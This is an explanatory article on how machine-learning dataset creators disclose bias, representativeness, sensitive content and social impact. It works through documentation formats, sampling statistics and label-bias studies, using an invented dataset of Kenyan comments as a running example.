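# Disclosing bias and social impact in machine-learning datasets

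## What a dataset disclosure is and what it is meant to do

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical records, used to train or test a model. A dataset disclosure is a written statement that accompanies a dataset and describes its makeup, faults, proper uses or likely effects. The dataset's creators, who make and publish it, write the disclosure mainly for its users, who train or test models with it. Researchers began proposing standard formats for these statements around 2018. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors who submit a dataset to include statements on bias, sensitive information, uses and social impact.

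### How a dataset shapes a model

Training works by repeated correction. To build software that flags abusive comments, for example, developers collect comments and ask people, called annotators, to label each one abusive or not. The training program gives the model a comment, compares the model's output with the annotator's label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the label. After many thousands of adjustments, the model has picked up the patterns in the labels, including the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators mistook a harmless slang word for an insult, the model will tend to flag that word. If the collection has few comments in some dialect, the model gets little correction on that dialect and usually does worse on it.

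Testing does not reliably expose such faults. Developers commonly hold back part of the dataset and measure how often the model's output matches the labels on that part. If the same annotators also labelled the training data, a model that has learned their mistakes scores well.

The consequences can be large. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) describes three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women. The paper also reports that Amazon stopped developing an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

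The sections below use an invented dataset as an example. It holds 20,000 online comments from Kenya, dating from January to August 2022, an election year. Of these, 16,000 are in English and 4,000 are in Swahili. Twelve annotators, ten of them from Nairobi, labelled the comments abusive or not abusive. The creators intend the dataset for training comment-moderation software.

A company in Mombasa that downloaded the file would see comments and labels, and with some effort it could count the languages. It could not learn from the file where the annotators lived, and a moderation team unaware of the election might mistake eight months of campaign argument for the ordinary tone of Kenyan debate.

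People in machine learning commonly use datasets they did not create. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed research on algorithmic fairness up to June 2021 and found 118 articles that used the same dataset, Adult, which comes from responses to a US government survey in March 1994. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, hosts more than 500,000 public ones, and its users created over 32,000 a month in 2025, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). Even the person who uploads a dataset there may not have made it, and so may not know how its creators chose or labelled the examples.

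### The formats and what they ask

The best-known format is the datasheet, a name borrowed from electronics. Manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A small imperfection in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit but ruin another, so the manufacturer reports it and the circuit's designer decides whether it matters. Gebru and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for datasets. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

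They spent about a year revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip questions on law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the authors moved them to the relevant stages of the work. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. None of the finished questions contains the word "bias", so readers have to infer bias from the answers to plainer questions, such as which groups the dataset identifies and how the creators checked that a sample was representative.

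Two other formats from 2018 cover different information. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed for language data, describe the language variety in a dataset and its speakers and annotators. A data statement for the Kenyan comments would give the annotators' first languages and backgrounds. The dataset nutrition label is mostly numerical. It shows how the values of each variable are distributed, alone and in combination with other variables. For the Kenyan comments, it might show the share of abusive labels in each language.

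Google's data cards began as a lighter version of the datasheet and put more weight on use. Google Research's *Avoid Ambiguous Use Cases* advises creators to take a firm position on how people should and should not use a dataset, and to explain the caveats for uses that are acceptable only under certain conditions. *Limitations, Benefits, and Uses*, a companion exercise from Google Research, asks a team to list the dataset's benefits, name the conditions that limit each one, and match each pair of benefit and condition to an intended use.

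The dataset card on Hugging Face is the documentation page that visitors see when they open a dataset. According to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the card's template mentioned social biases only as one kind of known limitation. After comments from colleagues and from the curators of an existing dataset, the designers expanded that part into "Considerations for Using the Data" and added a prompt on positive and negative social impact. They pre-filled every section with "More Information Needed", hoping that authors or other members of the community would replace it. The card remains voluntary, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* describes including information about potential biases as "a good idea".

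Croissant is a file in a fixed notation that describes a dataset to both programs and people without changing the data. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added a vocabulary for "responsible AI", taking its fields on bias, limitations and social impact from Hugging Face's documentation. MLCommons (2026) reported that some 700,000 datasets carried Croissant metadata by February 2026. That figure is little evidence of bias disclosure, because the hosting sites automatically fill in only core fields such as the name, the licence and the file structure, and someone still has to write the responsible-AI fields.

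The original specification gave that person little help, defining the bias field only as "Description of biases in dataset, if applicable". NeurIPS wrote fuller prompts for its 2026 requirement. They appear here beside those of the datasheet and the Hugging Face card.

| Topic | Datasheet | Hugging Face card (2021 template) | Croissant fields with the 2026 NeurIPS prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Which groups does the dataset identify, and in what proportions? Is the sample representative, and how did the creators check? | "Discussion of Biases" | Known or suspected selection bias, label bias or demographic skew, and the likely effect on a model |
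| Sensitive content | Separate questions on confidential data, on data that might offend or cause anxiety, and on data that reveal such things as ethnic origin, political opinions or health | "Personal and Sensitive Information" | Personal or sensitive information, such as gender, age, language, health data, and political or religious beliefs |
| Use | What have people used the dataset for, what else could it serve, and what should nobody use it for? | "Supported Tasks and Leaderboards" | Uses for which the creators have evidence of validity, uses for which they have none, and uses they advise against |
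| Social impact | No question under this name; asks about any analysis of the impact on the people in the data, and about uses that could treat groups unfairly | "Social Impact of the Dataset" | Positive and negative effects on society, risks of misuse, fairness to specific communities, and steps to limit harm |

Only the datasheet includes an explicit question about offensive material. Someone documenting the Kenyan comments could complete every Croissant field in the table, noting the languages and the political opinions in the text, without warning readers that the file is full of insults. But the datasheet largely leaves it to creators to raise wider effects on society. A later Hugging Face template adds an "Out-of-Scope Use" heading, which the 2021 card lacked.

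Authors can also answer a prompt without saying anything useful. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, tells them to be specific and give the actual distribution, and to avoid statements like "the dataset may contain demographic bias". For the Kenyan comments, that means writing that ten of the twelve annotators come from Nairobi and that four in five comments are in English. Readers can check both figures, at least in principle, and decide whether they matter for their intended use.

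The designers of these formats disagree about how much of a disclosure software should write. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets to be automated, because they hoped that answering by hand would make creators think about their choices. MLCommons wants to automate the record of a dataset's history as far as possible. Software cannot yet fill in the harder fields reliably. When Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that extract Croissant metadata from research papers, the systems made their largest errors in the long responsible-AI fields, where the facts are scattered across a paper. Better extraction would save labour, but it could collect only what the creators had already written.

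None of these formats certifies that a disclosure is true. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, add that a datasheet gives reviewers no systematic way to judge a dataset's quality. The software check at NeurIPS tests whether a Croissant file is valid and sufficiently complete and, where possible, whether the data load, so it would not catch a false statement about the annotators.

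### The case for disclosure

People who design documentation formats usually justify them by appeal to transparency and accountability. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications on such tools and found that they often leave unclear how documentation is supposed to produce its value. The NeurIPS organisers put the usual argument in a sentence. Standard information about a dataset's creation, limits and intended use, write Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, helps researchers understand when and how they can use the data, and so reduces misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. Spelled out, that argument needs five premises:

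1. Creators know the relevant facts or can find them out.
2. They will write the facts down.
3. Users will read what the creators write.
4. Reading it will change what users do.
5. The change will reduce harm.

The following sections test these premises, all of which must hold for a disclosure to reduce harm. Even if each premise is likely to hold, all five together may not be. For example, if each held four times in five when the earlier ones did, a disclosure would reduce harm in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

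Every link is open to doubt. Dataset creators often lack the facts they need. To find a bias against a group, they may need to know who belongs to it, but people who scrape comments from the web seldom know the writers' ages or ethnicities. Gebru and colleagues concede this, and also that no creator can foresee every use. The creators of the Kenyan dataset could easily say where their annotators live, but they might be unable to say which communities the commenters come from.

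Dataset creators who have the facts may withhold them because writing takes time and a frank answer can expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. Conference rules and some laws now encourage disclosure, but dataset papers still describe intended uses far more often than biases or sensitive attributes.

Publishing documentation about a dataset does not ensure that the people who use the dataset will read it. Documentation from 2019 showed that nobody can reliably recover applicants' sex from German Credit, a popular dataset of loan applicants. Yet Fabris and colleagues list eight studies from 2020 and 2021 that used sex in this dataset as the attribute to protect from discrimination. The correction appeared separately from the dataset, and the researchers may never have seen it.

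A user who reads that only a fifth of the Kenyan comments are in Swahili can add Swahili comments, test the two languages separately, restrict the software to English or look for another dataset. The user can also carry on as before, which is likely when the deadline is near and no better dataset exists. Some changes would not help, such as switching to a dataset with worse faults and no disclosure. McMillan-Major and colleagues also warn that creators may describe a harm and then consider themselves excused from doing anything about it.

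Disclosure might also work without an outside reader. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) distinguish four mechanisms by which documentation could help: it can inform people about responsible use, help teams work together on risks, prompt developers to think about ethics, and strengthen an organisation's general practices. Only the first depends on all five premises. Winecoff and Bogen found mixed support for the four mechanisms in the 21 empirical studies they reviewed.

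The shorter route depends heavily on timing. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before they collect any data. If the creators of the Kenyan dataset had done so, asking who would label the data might have led them to hire annotators from Mombasa or Kisumu. Creators who first consider that question after the data is labeled can only add a warning.

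## Representativeness and the population the data stand for

Dataset creators often call their data representative. The word can mean at least four things:

- Random sample: chance decided which cases entered the dataset, and each case in the population had a known probability of selection.
- Matching proportions: each group makes up the same share of the dataset as of the population.
- Equal groups: each group has the same number of cases.
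- Sufficient cases: each group has enough cases for the task, whatever its share.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through more than a century of statistics and politics. They found all of these meanings in use, along with looser ones such as "typical", and concluded that the word usually needs further explanation.

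### Meeting one meaning and failing another

Random sampling matches a population's mix of groups only on average. A random sample of 100 comments from a platform that is half Swahili will, about 4% of the time, contain fewer than 40 Swahili comments or more than 60. Larger samples tend to be closer to the true proportions. Statisticians also deliberately give small groups a higher chance of selection, then correct for it with weights when they calculate results. Anyone who trains a model on the data without those weights is using a sample that overrepresents the small groups.

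A sample can match a population's proportions without being randomly selected. In his early opinion polls, George Gallup set quotas that mirrored important divisions in the population, then left interviewers to find people who fitted them. A sample chosen this way may still differ from the population on any trait the quotas don't cover. Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo, who suggests that the polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. The creators of a comment dataset could make a similar mistake if they met a quota of half Swahili comments but took every comment from political pages.

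The word "typical" is even easier to misuse. In *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd wrote that they had wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also chose Muncie for its small Black and foreign-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers and churches still treated the book as a portrait of America.

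A dataset that matches the population's proportions can still serve a small group badly. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) trained models to predict income from the census records of working Californians. One training sample of about 31,000 records matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another of about the same size deliberately favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. When tested on other Californians, the model trained on the matching sample had the smaller average error (a mean squared error of 0.79, against 0.83).

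The ranking reversed in comparisons between groups. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californian records, or about 280 people in a matching sample of that size. On a measure of how far predicted incomes differed between Native American and White people, where 0 means no difference, the matching sample scored 0.24 and the varied sample 0.16. The varied sample also did better on a second measure, which took actual incomes into account. In a test on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the varied sample did better in 41 of the 50 places.

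A developer who wants the model to have the lowest average error in California should therefore match proportions, and one who plans to use it elsewhere should probably seek variety. However, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an experiment by other researchers in which selecting images for visual variety did not always improve the balance of men and women. The method fails when the program cannot tell pictures of the two groups apart.

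A test set with groups of equal size can be good even if it resembles no real population. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of face photographs, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another. They then built a more even set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. This set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

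These politicians were not a random sample, and as a group they do not match any country's population. But the set included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to measure how well software worked on them. Buolamwini and Gebru used it in 2017 to test the three commercial gender classification programs mentioned in the previous section. Overall, the programs classified 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces correctly, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

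This gap would have been much harder to see in the older set, IJB-A, where only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. IBM's program had the highest overall error rate of the three, 12.1%. With the same error rate in each group but IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5%.

Dataset papers seldom distinguish between these meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS in 2021. Of these, 61% appealed to the variety of the data and 14% to matching proportions. In 38%, there was some discussion of whether something other than chance had shaped the selection, mostly to admit that it had. Another finding was that 9% claimed without support that their data were representative. One paper, for example, called a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".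 The datasheet may have encouraged the emphasis on variety, because its question about representativeness offers "geographic coverage" as an example. More encouragingly, all 108 papers gave some account of their sampling.

### The representation ratio and the margin of error

The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the target population, meaning the people, texts or situations that developers intend a model to work on. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match, and a ratio below 1 means that the group is underrepresented in the dataset.

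Suppose the company in Mombasa runs a platform where half the comments are in Swahili and half in English. Swahili makes up 20% of the Kenyan dataset, so its representation ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. For English the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6.

Suppose also that the company trains a model on most of the dataset and tests it on a random tenth, which contains 1,600 English and 400 Swahili comments. The model labels 92% of the English comments correctly and 76% of the Swahili ones. The overall accuracy depends on the mix:

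- On the dataset's mix: 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 76% = 88.8%
- On the platform's mix: 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 76% = 84%

The company would expect about 11 mistakes in every 100 comments and get 16, because its test comments were a random sample of the dataset, not of the platform. Chasalow and Levy warn that developers commonly say a model "generalizes" when it does well on held-back data, although those data share every peculiarity of the original collection.

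Because the ratio depends on the target population, creators cannot calculate it for every user. On a platform where a tenth of the comments are in Swahili, the same dataset would have a Swahili ratio of 2. Creators can publish the counts and the population they had in mind, and users who know each group's share of their own population can then calculate the ratio themselves.

The ratio also says nothing about size. A dataset of 50 comments, ten of them in Swahili, would have the same ratio of 0.4 and be nearly useless for testing. To judge whether a group has enough test cases, users need a margin of error. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately

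1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for the 400 Swahili comments and 1.3 points for the 1,600 English ones, so the 16-point gap between the languages is far too large to be due to sampling chance. But measuring Swahili accuracy as precisely as English would take nearly 4,000 Swahili test comments, which is almost every Swahili comment in the dataset and would leave hardly any for training.

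Error rates are harder to measure precisely for smaller groups because they have fewer cases. If a tenth of the Swahili test comments are abusive, the company has only 40 comments for measuring how much Swahili abuse its software catches. If the software catches half of them, the margin of error is more than 15 percentage points either way. By the same formula, the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A would give a margin of about 20 points around IBM's error rate, compared with about 6 points for the 270 in the newer set.

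These margins account only for random sampling error and assume that the test cases are independent. Comments from the same argument resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider. No formula can estimate how closely comments from the 2022 election resemble those from a later year.

The two numbers also need different remedies. Reweighting the test results to the platform's mix corrects the overall figure but leaves the software just as bad at Swahili. Adding Swahili test comments narrows the margin of error. The company would probably need more or better Swahili training data to raise the 76%.

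### What to disclose

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose that dataset creators state the purpose and target population, say which meaning of "representative" they adopted, describe the sampling in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and judge the result against that purpose. Users also need to know the counts and how the creators decided who belonged to which group.

| What to state | What this means for the Kenyan comments |
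|---|---|
| Target population | Comments in English and Swahili on Kenyan websites, with the period for which the creators think the data hold |
| Sampling method | The websites, the dates (January to August 2022), any search words, and whether chance or a person picked the comments |
| Counts by group and by combination | 16,000 English and 4,000 Swahili comments, with a table of language by month and by label |
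| How the creators determined group membership | Whether a program or a person identified the language, and where comments that mix the two languages went |
| What is unknown | The commenters' ages, regions and ethnic communities, if nobody recorded them |

The period when data were collected matters because the population they represent may no longer exist. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s sold African Americans policies with only two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. The insurers justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Activists replied that figures from a time so close to slavery could not represent the future, and that African Americans had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were accurate. Disclosing the collection dates can help users judge whether data are outdated, but it cannot settle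 whether accurate data would justify unequal treatment.

Combinations of groups matter because a dataset can look balanced overall when its subgroups are not. In the *Gender Shades* photographs, every politician from Senegal and Rwanda was darker-skinned and every one from Iceland was lighter-skinned. The European portraits also tended to be sharper, so judging from the totals alone, higher error rates for darker-skinned people could have come from poorer photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru published the breakdown by country and repeated the test on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and both skin types were present. The programs' error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women.

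Combining attributes quickly produces many groups. In the Californian income data, two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands make 54 groups, some of them tiny. Dataset creators cannot report every combination, so they have to choose those most likely to matter for the intended use.

Users also need to know who assigned people to groups, and how. For the parliamentary portraits, a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, so a reader can tell that "female" here means that observers took the person for a woman. German Credit needed the same kind of note, because some users treated sex as a known trait, although Fabris and colleagues report that nobody can reliably recover it.

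*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project that drew up guidance on gaps in such records. Eighteen concern documentation and the rest concern use. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 people from 25 countries voted on drafts. Participation fell to 71 by the third online round, and online voters removed no items. A meeting of 26 people then cut three items and added one. The process shows broad agreement about what health datasets should disclose, but it did not test whether disclosure makes medical software safer.

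Alderman and colleagues explain how groups disappear from health records. Staff may put a small group under "other", leave the relevant field blank, or delete patients who do not fit a male or female category. The file may then look complete. Alderman and colleagues recommend that creators report any information that is unavailable, and that everyone else treat silence about limitations as a limitation in itself. They define the relevant groups according to the intended use, as people whose shared traits, or combinations of traits such as age and gender, have a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes.

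Dataset creators often cannot fix the gaps in representation they find. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026) points out that health records reflect the aims, location and budget of whoever first collected them. A hospital that cannot add patients it never treated can still describe who they probably were.

### When a collection hides its weakest language

Many multilingual datasets are described by totals such as "14 languages, 20,000 examples", but the part in any one language may be much smaller or worse than the totals suggest. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the parts in three languages of datasets for detecting harmful content, such as hate speech, or for testing how models handle it. They chose Hausa as a language with little such data, Swahili as one with more, and French as one with plenty.

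The audit covered 21 resources, of which 20 counted as separate datasets. These contained 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, the auditors filled in 31 fields covering details such as its size, the origin of the text, the annotators and the terms of access. They checked the entries against the original paper's methods section and its tables for each language, and against the released files where these existed.

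Their clearest example is UbuntuGuard, a collection of safety policies and conversations in ten African languages. Its creators produced the material from English by machine translation, using the same steps for each language. They scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but the creators released both. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the language itself was not the obstacle. This is only one automatic score on one collection, but the creators chose both the score and the threshold. A developer who read only that the collection covered ten languages would not have known that the Hausa policies fell below that threshold.

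Other slices were smaller than described. The paper on TukaBench, a set of test prompts, describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but the auditors found 300 in the released files. The NaijaOffens page describes 17,150 labelled tweets but contains none. The auditors still count NaijaOffens among their seven Hausa slices, so a developer could obtain at most six.

Swahili has the most slices of the three languages, but they share much of their text. The Swahili slice of AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset, consists of relabelled tweets from three earlier collections. Another team merged the same three collections into a political hate-speech dataset of 101,014 items. Adding up the published totals therefore counts many tweets more than once, and testing a model on both datasets does not provide two independent tests.

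The language label can also mislead. PolitiKweli, one of the collections that both teams reused, has 6,345 tweets that mix Swahili with English and only 211 purely in Swahili. Whether that suits the company in Mombasa depends on how its own users write.

Onuoha and colleagues also compared coverage of six kinds of harm, counting only text originally written in each language. French and Swahili each had such text for four kinds, and Hausa for two. Neither African language had any on self-harm or sexual content. Swahili had original text on misinformation, from a dataset about an election, while French had only translations. The total amount of data in a language therefore poorly predicts which harms lack coverage. The labels were also hard to judge, because only six of the 25 slices came with a figure for how often annotators of that language agreed.

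The audit has weaknesses. Only one person graded each slice, and the team did not measure how consistently different people would have graded them, an omission it criticizes in others. The team found datasets through targeted searches and by following citations, so it may have missed some. It also covered only three languages, which cannot represent all the rest. These limits weaken the overall grades more than the individual findings, such as the number of prompts, which anyone can check by opening a file. The team also published its completed forms with reasons for each judgement.

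They mainly recommend a table with one row per language, giving the size of each slice, the origin of its text and the checks on its quality. For the Kenyan comments, the table would need only two rows. They also ask creators to compare the released files with the paper, trace any reused text to its source, and explain why an agreement figure is missing. Some creators have a good reason to omit it, such as sparing annotators from reading more abuse than necessary.

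The creator of a single dataset cannot disclose a skew across a whole field. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets for fairness research and found that nearly 60% came from the United States. A method that worked on all 44 might still fail in Kenya, even if each creator had described the data carefully.

### Privacy and false categories

To count people by group, someone has to record who belongs to each group, and doing so can endanger people. Chasalow and Levy note that the pursuit of representative data can lead to surveillance, particularly of those least able to resist it, and that accurate data may be the most dangerous kind. Some critics therefore want less data collection rather than better coverage. A 2019 workshop on the subject was titled "Please Don't Include Us".

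This is a strong argument against collecting some data, but a weaker one against disclosure. The creators of the Kenyan dataset can write that they did not record ethnic community without exposing anybody. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets of people walking, recommends that creators publish demographic totals where this is ethical and lawful. It also asks them to distinguish traits they never collected, traits they collected but did not release, and traits they left out for ethical reasons. A user can then ask the creators to run a test by group if they hold a trait privately, but should not try to guess a trait they left out to protect people.

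Totals are safer to publish than individual records, but they can still identify people. If a table shows one elderly Swahili-speaking woman from a particular village, her neighbours may recognise her. Creators can merge small groups to prevent this, but doing so hides those groups in an "other" category. A reasonable compromise is to name the merged groups and explain why they were combined.

Leaving a trait out of a dataset does not guarantee protection from discrimination. Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms can infer race without being trained to. Omitting the trait also makes it harder to check whether the software makes more mistakes on one group. Developers can limit people's exposure by recording traits only for a small test set. Buolamwini and Gebru used public figures whose portraits governments had already published under permissive licences. Developers can also recruit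 consenting volunteers, though volunteers may differ from the population. Laws on sensitive traits may narrow these choices.

The other objection is that the categories themselves may be wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru rejected race as a label because skin tone varies widely within a race, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. The six-point skin scale they used instead distinguishes lighter tones better than darker ones, and they acknowledged that their two gender labels did not cover everyone.

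Researchers may also apply categories from the places where they work to data from elsewhere. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 publications on AI bias and found that authors based in the United States led 48.7% of them. They worry that the field treats definitions from a few countries as universal. The study did not test whether those definitions fail elsewhere, but the Kenyan case illustrates the risk. American racial categories would put most of the commenters in a single group and miss the differences between Kenyan communities.

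Creators can reduce the problem by working with people from the place concerned to choose categories, letting respondents describe themselves, and allowing several answers or none. They should publish the wording of the question along with the counts. Tailoring categories and answers in this way makes datasets harder to compare, because one dataset may count only people whose first language is Swahili as "Swahili speakers", while another counts anyone who writes it.

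## Describing bias by its source, direction and size

Users cannot tell from the number of comments in each language whether the annotators judged both languages by the same standard. Uneven judgement is one of several things people mean by "bias" in a dataset. A bias is a systematic skew that pushes results in the same direction each time, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Bias can enter a dataset in at least five ways.

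| Kind of bias | How it arises | Possible example in the Kenyan comments |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | The way cases enter the dataset makes them differ systematically from the target population | The creators take Swahili comments only from political pages, where arguments are fiercer |
| Measurement and label bias | The recorded value differs from the thing it stands for, and the error differs between groups | Annotators mistake Swahili slang for insults |
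| Filtering bias | A cleaning step removes more of one group's harmless material | A list of banned English words includes one that is spelled like an ordinary Swahili word |
| Stereotyped association | The text links a group with good or bad qualities | Comments mention one community mostly alongside words for crime |
| Accurate record of an unjust past | The data correctly record the results of unfair treatment | Women candidates did receive more abuse, and the labels show it |

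The remedies differ. New annotators could correct the labels on the slang, but they would not change the labels on comments about women candidates, because those labels are right. The problem there arises when a model learns to treat a woman candidate's name as a sign of abuse and flags polite comments about her too.

All five kinds of bias can occur without a shortage of data about a group, though a shortage can make them worse. If the creators added Swahili comments until they made up half the dataset but kept the same annotators, the dataset would contain more mislabelled slang, and the Swahili comments could still all come from political pages. A filter can delete harmless comments in a language even when many others remain, and a community can appear in thousands of comments that are nearly all hostile. American insurers in the 1880s had plenty of data too, since the death rates they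 cited came from a national census.

A shortage of data from one group does not prove that a dataset is biased. For example, creators might keep every English comment but only a random tenth of the Swahili ones. They have under-represented Swahili on purpose, but if the labels are sound and the creators publish the sampling rates, users can correct the totals with weights.

### Five things to state

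"The data may contain biases" is true of every dataset, so it gives a user no reason to do anything differently. A useful statement covers five points:

- Source: the step that introduced the bias, such as collection, labelling or filtering.
- Direction: which group the bias affects, and which way the error runs.
- Size: an estimate, with its margin of error.
- Evidence: who measured the bias, how, on how many cases and against what standard.
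- Tasks affected: the uses for which the bias matters, and any for which it does not.

The direction of a bias is easy to leave out. If the company in Mombasa reads only that the labels are "less reliable in Swahili", it cannot tell whether its software will delete innocent comments or let abuse through. The obvious fix for either problem makes the other worse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out that making a filter less sensitive spares the speakers of a dialect some false accusations but also protects them less from real abuse.

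Suppose that the creators of the Kenyan dataset recruit a second panel, made up of first-language speakers of Swahili and of English. The panel reads randomly chosen comments, without seeing the original labels, until it has found 400 in each language that it judges harmless. The creators then look up the labels. The original annotators had called 60 of the Swahili comments abusive (15%) and 20 of the English ones (5%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a difference between two shares is approximately

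1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

With 0.15 and 0.05 as the shares and 400 comments in each group, this gives about 4 points, so the true gap probably lies between 6 and 14 points. The creators could write:

The original annotators labelled harmless Swahili comments abusive more often than harmless English ones. First-language speakers reviewed a random selection of comments without seeing the labels and picked out 400 in each language that they judged harmless. The original annotators had labelled 15% of these Swahili comments and 5% of the English ones abusive, a gap of 10 percentage points (margin of error about 4). Ten of the twelve original annotators came from Nairobi and may have misread slang from elsewhere, but nobody has tested this explanation. Software trained on these labels will probably flag too many harmless Swahili comments, and testing it against the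 same labels will not reveal the problem. The gap does not affect uses of the dataset that don't involve the labels. Nobody has checked how often the original annotators missed real abuse.

The effect of a 10-point gap depends on how common abuse is. Suppose the panel would judge nine in ten comments harmless in both languages. The dataset would then hold 3,600 harmless Swahili comments, about 540 of them labelled "abusive", and 400 abusive ones. Even if the annotators caught all 400, about 57% of the Swahili "abusive" labels would be wrong, compared with 31% of the English ones. The creators should therefore also publish how many comments the panel had to read to find its sample of 400.

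The lack of a check for missed abuse is a serious gap. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if testers report only harmless text wrongly flagged as abuse. A system that barely recognises a language may flag very little text in it, whether abusive or harmless.

The comparison is also between two sets of people, and either set can make mistakes. If the Swahili readers on the second panel were more tolerant than the English readers, a gap would appear even with perfectly consistent original annotators. Asking some bilingual readers to judge both languages would help separate the two explanations.

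### Dialect and the labels on tweets

A well-known measurement of label bias concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not confined to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A program used each tweet's words to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in the dialect. In the smaller collection, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the larger collection, its correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

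Those correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". Some slurs are friendly when used within a community, so the search could have produced an unrepresentative sample of the dialect. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets in different dialects are, on average, equally toxic.

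Their labelling experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer to whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone was 0.55 without the extra information and 0.44 with either kind. The tweets were the same, so the information must have caused the difference. But three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

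Models trained on the tweets added to the annotators' bias. The model trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the test tweets in African American English that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in the variety associated with White Americans. Relabelling alone might not fix this. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model can learn a false link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

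Later studies mostly support the finding but complicate its explanation. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) gathered ratings of 15 posts from 641 people and found that more conservative raters tended to score African American English as more toxic. Recording where annotators live would not reveal this tendency. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in the dialect as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English.

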